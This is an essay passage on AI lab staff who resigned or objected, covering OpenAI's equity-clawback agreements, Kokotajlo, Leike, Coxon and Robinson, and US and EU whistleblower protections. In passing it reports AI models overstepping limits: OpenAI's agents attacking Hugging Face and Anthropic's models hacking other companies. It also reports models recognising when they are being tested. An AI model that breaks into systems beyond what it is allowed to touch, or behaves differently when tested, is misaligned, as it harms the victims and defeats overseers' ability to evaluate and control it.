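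Another version most closely resembles being told that someone else will do it anyway. Eight people chose in turn, and each could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of those who chose later took the money. Among those who chose first, 43.3 percent took it in the first round, similar to the share among people deciding alone. In the second round, after most of them had seen their group's donation destroyed, 76.7 percent took it.

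Some of this may not be rationalization. Once someone has destroyed the donation, refusing the money helps nobody, so a person who cares only about consequences has no reason to refuse. Participants also did not seem to distort their beliefs about one another to excuse themselves. In the charity experiment, they greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, and observers with nothing at stake made similar estimates.

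A lab also differs from these groups because one person's refusal can slow the work a little without stopping it. The experiments still show how expecting others to act badly can help make that expectation come true. Each participant who took the money because somebody else probably would made that prediction more accurate for the rest of the group.

Some people believe that someone else would have done the same thing in their place but don't accept this as an excuse. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping hide the energy company Enron's losses, said the company would have found someone else if he had refused. In a remark that Falk and colleagues quote, he added, "but that doesn't excuse it", and compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that another person would have committed it.

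## What does it cost to object, and what protects those who do?

When a researcher quits over capability work, her biggest loss is usually shares in the company, because skilled AI staff find new jobs easily. Until 2024, OpenAI also threatened to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it.

### How pay in shares works at a private lab

Many frontier labs pay their staff largely in shares, or in units that work much like shares. Employees receive a grant when they join, but it vests, or becomes theirs, in instalments. In Silicon Valley this typically takes four years, and often nothing vests in the first twelve months. OpenAI dropped that initial wait for new staff in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, so a recruit who dislikes what she finds there no longer has to stay a year to leave with some equity.

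Suppose a lab grants a researcher shares worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, and she leaves after 18 months. She keeps $1.5 million of the original grant and forfeits $2.5 million. If the company's value has tripled since she joined, the forfeited shares are worth $7.5 million when she leaves. Companies also tend to make new grants to people they want to keep, so a successful researcher nearly always has more shares about to vest, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

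Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. They don't trade on a stock exchange, and the company can usually block a private sale. Most staff wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call shares in this industry "both the paycheck and the leash". A lab loses much of this control once it lists on a stock exchange, which Anthropic began preparing to do in the autumn of 2026.

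Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, whatever their reason for leaving. A threat to take away vested shares, or to exclude someone from the next tender offer, is more worrying because the company can make it depend on what that person says after leaving.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for the rest of his life. He refused, even though he stood to lose vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo put it at 85 percent or more of his family's net worth.

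The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was satisfied with OpenAI or had signed. Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos under a similar order not to explain himself, but his came from wartime army intelligence.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. He added that the company was already rewriting its exit papers.

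Piper published some of those papers on 22 May. Altman had signed documents in April 2023 that gave an OpenAI holding company power over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling one departing employee that keeping vested units required signing a release within 60 days. Kwon apologised and said that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. The exit letter stated the threat plainly, so at least some senior people had reason to know about it, though Altman may well have signed the corporate papers without reading every clause.

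The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. In June, after CNBC reported that OpenAI could exclude former staff from tender offers, the company said they could sell on the same terms as current staff.

Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and asked AI companies to make four commitments:

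- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

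The last request was the most ambitious, because it would have let employees decide for themselves that the official routes had failed.

### Why OpenAI backed down

Press exposure was the main reason OpenAI released its former staff. Kokotajlo's refusal did OpenAI very little harm while nobody outside knew about it. It may have helped prompt the rewriting of the exit papers, since Kwon's "month earlier" falls around the time Kokotajlo left. But the release came only after the press had the documents, six days after the first article.

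Bad publicity alone may not explain the speed. OpenAI's current employees held the same kind of equity, and both they and the people OpenAI was trying to hire learned from Vox that the company might be able to cancel it. The leaders of its long-term safety team had also resigned that week, which drew more attention to the story. Kokotajlo's sacrifice made the story much harder to dismiss, because he had nothing to gain financially from telling it.

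Whistleblowers later complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the complaint became public in July. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman in August. Anthropic also changed its practice. In July, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

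OpenAI gave up little it needed when it dropped the threat to cancel people's shares. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's, and the change did not delay any model. The episode is good evidence that publicity can free people to speak, but it does little to show that publicity can slow capability work.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law misses AI risks

American whistleblower law has developed one industry at a time, usually after a disaster, and no single federal law protects everyone. The collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The 2008 financial crisis led to stronger rules under the Dodd-Frank Act.

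The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, but it covers only government employees. In the private sector, federal law generally protects only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of lawbreaking.

This is a serious problem for AI staff because training a model that might escape its developer's control is mostly legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government body. A colleague who reported the company for falsifying its accounts would have had much stronger legal protection.

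Even a protected employee has to show that she was punished because of her warning. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. The same difficulty arose in October, when one of three employees OpenAI had fired attributed the firing to their concern for safety (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

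### California's thresholds

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law written for frontier labs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks by making companies disclose how they manage those risks, and whistleblowers are one way to check the disclosures.

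SB 53 protects employees who report a breach of the law itself or a danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The employee needs reasonable grounds for thinking such an incident could happen, but it need not have happened already.

A threshold of 50 deaths is low for someone who fears human extinction. It mainly excludes smaller failures, such as a model that breaks into one company's computers and steals data. Those failures are often the best available evidence of a larger danger, so an employee may have to argue that a modest incident points to a hypothetical catastrophe before she can be sure the law covers her.

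California's SB 53 also leaves out most lab staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a lab's risk team, but probably not a pretraining researcher who notices something alarming in her own results. The law is strong in one respect, because it forbids labs even to write a contract that would stop covered employees from reporting.

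### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. These workers could report breaches of federal law and dangers to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths.

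An employee would be protected if she reasonably believed what she reported, even if she was mistaken. She could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager with the power to investigate. If the company then punished her, she would have to show only that her report contributed to its decision. She could get her job back with double back pay, and the company could not force the case into private arbitration.

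Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to one phrase. The bill protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, wording that nobody has defined and that no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as setting up a working group, and argue that the employee had no protection.

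Removing the phrase seems right. It does give a company a chance to fix a problem before an employee takes it to the government, and a lab that promptly repairs a fault has arguably done what everyone wants. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court judges her employer's response, and she can rarely know how a court will rule. Gitau and colleagues recommend the removal. Three of the four work for or with groups that campaign for stronger protection, so they are not neutral, but this objection to the phrase doesn't depend on trusting them.

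The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, which Grassley does not chair. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 organisations urged the health and labour committee's chairman to back the bill. They cited complaints from the signatories of the Right to Warn open letter, so that letter was at least useful to later campaigners.

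In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a better chance of becoming law than one waiting in committee. By mid-October the full House had passed one version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and the whistleblower protections were not yet law.

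### The European rules

The European Union's general whistleblower directive, which member states have turned into national laws, has covered reports that a company has broken the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees and former staff, and they cannot sign its protections away. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason.

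The directive still covers only reports of lawbreaking, but that is less of an obstacle under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. A lab that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law in Europe while doing nothing illegal in most of the United States. It is much less clear how far this helps an employee in San Francisco with an American contract.

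| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | In force |
| Most US state laws | Private employees | Lawbreaking | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier lab staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or danger from a catastrophic risk | In force |
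| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI companies' employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger that the company has not dealt with appropriately | Proposed |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, volunteers, trainees and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | In force |

### The latest federal bills

Other members of Congress have written much broader AI bills, and whistleblower protections have sometimes been dropped in redrafting. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) emphasised that the draft would override state laws, but the draft also included whistleblower protections for the whole industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute,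 calls these protections the best-thought-out part of the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July but left the protections out. The bill would have let any member of the public, including employees, report an AI incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. But as the Canary post points out, nothing would have stopped an employer from firing an employee who did. In October Trahan co-introduced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That bill would probably apply to most AI companies.

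By December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so California's protections could stay in place.

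The SAFE AI Act could change a worried employee's position more than the other two, because it would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the companies used them. She would have an official nearby who understood the models and could check her claims, but who couldn't protect her job. Hashim points out that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which is a long time in AI.

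### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to keep secrets, some of them related to safety. A leaked training method could help a less careful rival catch up. A description of a security flaw a model has found could help criminals exploit it before anyone fixes it. Safety teams may also write more frankly about a model's faults if they don't expect their memos to be published. An employee who sees only part of a project can be sincerely wrong about the whole, and a leak can't be undone if the employee turns out to be mistaken.

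These are strong reasons to limit what staff publish, but weaker reasons to limit what they tell a regulator, who can also keep secrets. American law already reflects this in part. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. Again, this doesn't cover reports of dangers that aren't illegal.

A non-disparagement agreement is much harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing any. Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign one, and someone who freely accepts that money has a fair bargain. OpenAI instead threatened to take away compensation that departing staff had already earned if they didn't sign.

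Employers also have reason to worry about strong protections. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee's report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would help people who can't see their managers' private messages. But it would also give an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work a reason to file a safety complaint first.

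### What the proposed protections leave out

Grassley's bill would void a confidentiality agreement only once an employee had made a protected report, and it would not stop a company from writing one. Many people don't know that such agreements are unenforceable, and others don't want to spend years proving it, so an agreement can keep employees quiet even if no court would uphold it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when companies can't enforce them.

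SEC Rule 21F-17 already bars companies from trying to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, even if the attempt fails. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. A fine of that size might not deter a frontier lab. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

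Unpaid testers have even less protection. Labs let outside evaluators examine their models, often under unpaid partnerships. An evaluator might discover that a lab had published only its flattering test results, but Grassley's bill would probably not protect her from retaliation because she works for her own organisation, not for the lab. The lab could also cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, but not independent researchers who test public models without such an agreement.

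Similar wording has caused trouble before. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Grassley, who had helped write the law, protested that officials were reading it too narrowly. Congress amended the law in 2010.

The bill may also not cover the threat Kokotajlo faced. It provides for double back pay, but a court might not count cancelled shares as pay, or might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming share clawbacks as unlawful retaliation would settle the question. The bill has no provision on visas, although a foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country.

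Grassley's bill would protect employees who report to managers and officials, but not those who go to the press, which worked against OpenAI in 2024. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The European directive has a similar provision.

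## What have resignations from AI labs achieved?

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the contract OpenAI gave departing staff, and his refusal helped change those contracts. Most researchers who resign over safety want something bigger, such as a slower race between labs or a more careful company, and none of the best-known resignations has clearly achieved that. Some have drawn huge audiences, though, and some of the people who left have founded new labs.

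AI researchers who resign usually publish their reasons, whereas Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about why he left Los Alamos. Readers can compare what the researchers objected to, gave up and asked for with what happened afterwards. It is much harder to tell what would have happened if they had stayed, especially in 2026, when the labs' own models were breaking into other companies' computers.

### The founders of Anthropic

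Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Amodei has since said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that developers would also have to work on making them safe. The group shared the aim of OpenAI's leaders to build powerful AI but disagreed with them about how to do it.

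OpenAI carried on without them, releasing ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founding despite having lost some of the main people behind its language model GPT-3. Anthropic was cautious at first. In its 2023 explanation of its views on safety, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the company was a leading frontier developer and the fourth most valuable private company in the world.

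The founders left OpenAI and then did at least as much capability work at Anthropic. If they had all left the industry instead, it would have had fewer experienced people and one less competitor. The value of Anthropic's safety research, which the founders' supporters can cite, depends on how the other labs would have behaved without Anthropic. The race argument depends on the same question, which is unanswerable. The founders also gave up little in the end, because their stakes in Anthropic are almost certainly worth far more than anything they left behind.

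### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, according to Lawfare. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and both resigned in May 2024.

Explaining his resignation on X, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". He wanted OpenAI to put safety first and spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. How much he gave up by leaving is not public, but he may have been risking a lot of money, because he posted his criticism on the day Vox revealed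 that OpenAI could threaten its critics' vested shares.

The complaint about computing power was a good one because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount. But the company responded by dissolving the team almost immediately. On 28 May, OpenAI announced that its board had set up a safety committee and that the company had begun training its next frontier model. The same day, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue his research. In June, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, the second new lab to come out of a dispute over safety at OpenAI. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

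Lawfare concludes that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That goes somewhat too far, since a company can spread safety research across other teams. But closing the team would presumably have been harder if both its leaders had still been there to object. Leike continued his research at a lab he trusted more, and a safety researcher can reasonably call that a success, but his departure did not get OpenAI to adopt the priorities he had asked for.

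### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page, footnoted letter. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he was worried about "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. The letter mentioned successes such as defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked how little it explained about what was wrong.

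The coverage mentions no decision that Sharma wanted Anthropic to reverse, so the company had no specific demand to meet, and no change there is traceable to his letter. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that in the same month Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy that it had been prepared to keep even if its rivals did not. But Sharma wrote the letter for his team before he published it, so he may have meant it as a farewell, in which case it is unfair to count it as a failed protest.

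Tech Brew counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. One of them, OpenAI research scientist Zoë Hitzig, resigned over a specific decision, to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and announced her resignation in the New York Times. She thought that users had trusted the chatbot with an unprecedented record of their private thoughts, and that OpenAI was following the same path as Facebook.

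Sharma, like Leike, worked on safety. When a safety researcher quits, the lab can keep training models at the same speed, and those models may be less safe unless it finds an equally good replacement. Such a resignation can reduce the danger only by persuading other people to act. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, worked on capabilities.

### Coxon's case against both labs

In the second week of September 2026, Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic after four months there. He had spent three years in pretraining research, nearly all of it at OpenAI. He said he was leaving the industry, so unlike Leike or Anthropic's founders, he did not take his skills to a rival.

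He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to The Next Web's summary, he did not call their safety work fake, but thought it was too weak for the pressure they were under and that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems. If he is right, no change at a single lab would be enough, since Anthropic, for example, could hire twice as many safety researchers and still be in the race.

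In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it might later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that staff sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead. His daily work had made the danger more concrete to him, because models now regularly recognised that they were being tested.

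This admission about Anthropic makes Coxon more believable, since someone trying to damage the company would be unlikely to volunteer it. It also limits what his resignation can prove. Axios calls him a whistleblower, but he did not report any misconduct, and Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Kokotajlo's case was different because journalists could publish the contracts and ask OpenAI to explain a particular clause. Coxon offered a forecast from someone who had seen the work up close, which Anthropic could neither refute nor correct by changing a document. The Next Web reported soon afterwards that the company had not responded.

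Coxon lost his whole grant of Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Axios that nothing vests there until six months into the job, and he was two months short. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could give him a motive to attack its main rival, but he criticised both companies, and the controls he wants would probably make his OpenAI shares worth less.

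### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon's clearest effect was on his colleagues. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed his warning about extinction. They were responding to him directly, and probably would not have said this when they did without his post. But they already held these views and, unlike Coxon, they chose to keep their jobs. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best".

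Axios put his post at more than 115 million views within about two days. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) says that it reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the post reached fewer people than it had views, and fewer still read it to the end. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had said much the same before. The summer's hacking incidents and Hubinger's quick confirmation probably helped the warning spread.

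Some commentators credited Coxon with other events of the following weeks, though most of these also had causes that predated his post.

| Event | Connection with Coxon | Causes already at work |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development | Sanders said he shared Coxon's concerns | Sanders had already called for regulation |
| Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed a bill on safety testing | A news article asserted one | Members of Congress were alarmed by the summer's hacks |
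| Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI development should slow down | They spoke days after he resigned | The hacks, a July letter from lab staff and Jakub Pachocki's blog post |
| Anthropic warned investors of existential risks | Commentators demanded it after his post | Companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares to the public |
| New York City Council questioned the labs | The council's speaker invited him to testify | The council was considering several AI bills |

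The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the boldest claim for Coxon's influence. It says his letter achieved what a decade of hearings had not, by uniting Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. But the article gives no evidence that the letter led to the bill. It also appeared within a week of Coxon's post, and senators from opposing parties rarely negotiate and draft a bill that fast.

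Congress was also paying attention to the labs before Coxon resigned. In a letter that Representative Casar's office published in August, House members asked Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked other companies, and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan had introduced her bill on frontier models in July. SiliconANGLE reported that after Coxon resigned, she said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". His post gave her a chance to argue for action she already wanted. Public Citizen, a campaign group, responded to the resignation by complaining that members of Congress routinely voice concern about AI and pass nothing. Congress was still considering the main frontier AI bills in early December.

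The executives' statements are harder to assess. A post with that many views probably had some influence on when they spoke, but both labs had already paused some of their testing during the summer because of the hacks. Agreeing that everyone should slow down also doesn't commit any company to slowing down alone. At the end of September, President Trump, who has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", signed an agreement under which the companies would take voluntary steps and largely police themselves, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

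### The hearing in New York

Coxon testified to New York City Council on 5 October, alongside others who had recently left frontier labs. He does not appear to have testified to Congress himself. He told the council that AI could bring tremendous benefits, but that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of it, possibly ending in extinction. In his view, the labs had a start-up's habit of moving fast and fixing things later, which was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for AI.

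At the hearing, the companies' representatives answered questions in public, which his post could not make them do. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked them to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. She added that developers should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But the standard Dwyer set was stricter than it sounded, and critics can now ask OpenAI to show that its next model meets it.

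Coxon's fame probably helped to fill the room, but the companies came because of subpoenas or the threat of them. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not respond until the council subpoenaed it, and it testified at a second hearing later in the month. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes Menin calling that testimony "simply unacceptable".

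The council was considering three main proposals. The first would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies incur, the second would let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances, and the third would require outside approval of some systems before anyone used them in the city. The first would have done little for Coxon, who had no violation to report. The third comes closest to his view that companies should not make these decisions alone, but a city can control only what people use there, so it can't stop a lab in San Francisco from training a model.

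### Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's problem was its culture and that new rules alone would not fix it.

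OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He said the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and gave the breach of Hugging Face as his example. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where operators plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

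This request is more practical than Coxon's or Sharma's because OpenAI could hire nuclear safety engineers without waiting for its rivals or Congress. The comparison has limits, since engineers understand how a reactor overheats much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves, so they know where to put the backups. But the nuclear industry's safety practices should be easier to copy than its risk calculations. For example, a lab can require two people to approve a risky test without knowing exactly how likely it is to go wrong.

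OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It did not announce that it would adopt Robinson's approach, and at least some of this work was probably under way before he left. Earlier that week, before the essay came out, the company had also shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests, so the essay can't have caused that decision. The decision counts against the complaint that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, though a model that fails just before its launch also fits Robinson's description of trial and error.

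It is unclear what Robinson gave up. On a typical four-year schedule, he would already have owned seven-eighths of his first grant of shares. Some readers thought people who resign for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge motives, but wealth doesn't make a criticism of safety procedures wrong, and a researcher who needs her salary may find it much harder to make the same criticism.

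### Do the objectors leave a more compliant staff behind?

Hirschman worried that exit deprives an organisation of the people most likely to complain, and OpenAI's record in 2024 fits this fairly well. By August, eight more researchers had followed Leike and Sutskever out (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half the staff working on long-term AI risks had left. One of the eight, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had taken over responsibility for alignment after Leike left, then followed him to Anthropic within three months. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage resigned in October, OpenAI also disbanded his team, which had studied how ready the world was for very capable AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in mid-2024 that most remaining employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after.

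But OpenAI still had critics on its staff. Robinson stayed through the departures of 2024 and kept working on safety for two more years. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, has called for a slowdown, and OpenAI researchers signed the July letter. However, people who are willing to sign a letter may not be willing to refuse to train a model, so the staff could have become both more outspoken and more compliant.

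Companies also force some objectors out. Shortly before Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that the public couldn't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what kind of information was involved. Bot Mutiny notes that there was no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's decision. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may have made colleagues more cautious about raising concerns.

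Resignations may also have concentrated worried researchers at particular labs. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon, who had worked at both, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and that OpenAI's had not absorbed them. If worried researchers keep moving to the lab they trust most, the other labs will have fewer people to object when something goes wrong. But Anthropic attracted worried researchers from the beginning, so the difference Coxon noticed would probably exist even if nobody had left OpenAI in 2024. Having worried staff also doesn't necessarily stop a lab from racing, which was Coxon's main complaint about Anthropic.

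The people who leave AI labs are not necessarily the most principled, since many leave for better offers. To test whether resignations make a workforce more compliant, researchers would need to ask the same employees what they would refuse to do, before and after a wave of resignations. The labs have not published any survey like this.

Coxon urged his former colleagues to demand different conditions, which they could do by quitting or by acting together while keeping their jobs.

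## What have staff petitions and collective pressure achieved?

Google's staff got the company to give up a military contract in 2018, and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman his job back in 2023. But no staff petition has clearly made a frontier lab slow its capability work. More than a thousand lab employees signed a letter about the pace of AI in July 2026, but they addressed it to the US government and did not ask their own employers to change anything.

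### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage automatically. Google took a contract to help, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and many of its employees learned about it only from press reports in March 2018. The company said its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Employees who objected replied that the military could use the same analysis to choose whom to bomb.

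Google employees wrote in an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed when The New York Times published the letter in April. More than 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

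Nine engineers went further than signing and declined to build an "air gap" that managers wanted from their team. The feature keeps a customer's data on computers physically separate from everyone else's, and Google needed it to compete for the most sensitive military work. According to Bloomberg, the company postponed it.

On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later, Pichai published a set of AI Principles, in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. He also said that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, so the employees got less than they had asked for. In October, Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its principles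 and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The engineers' refusal may have contributed to the lack of certifications.

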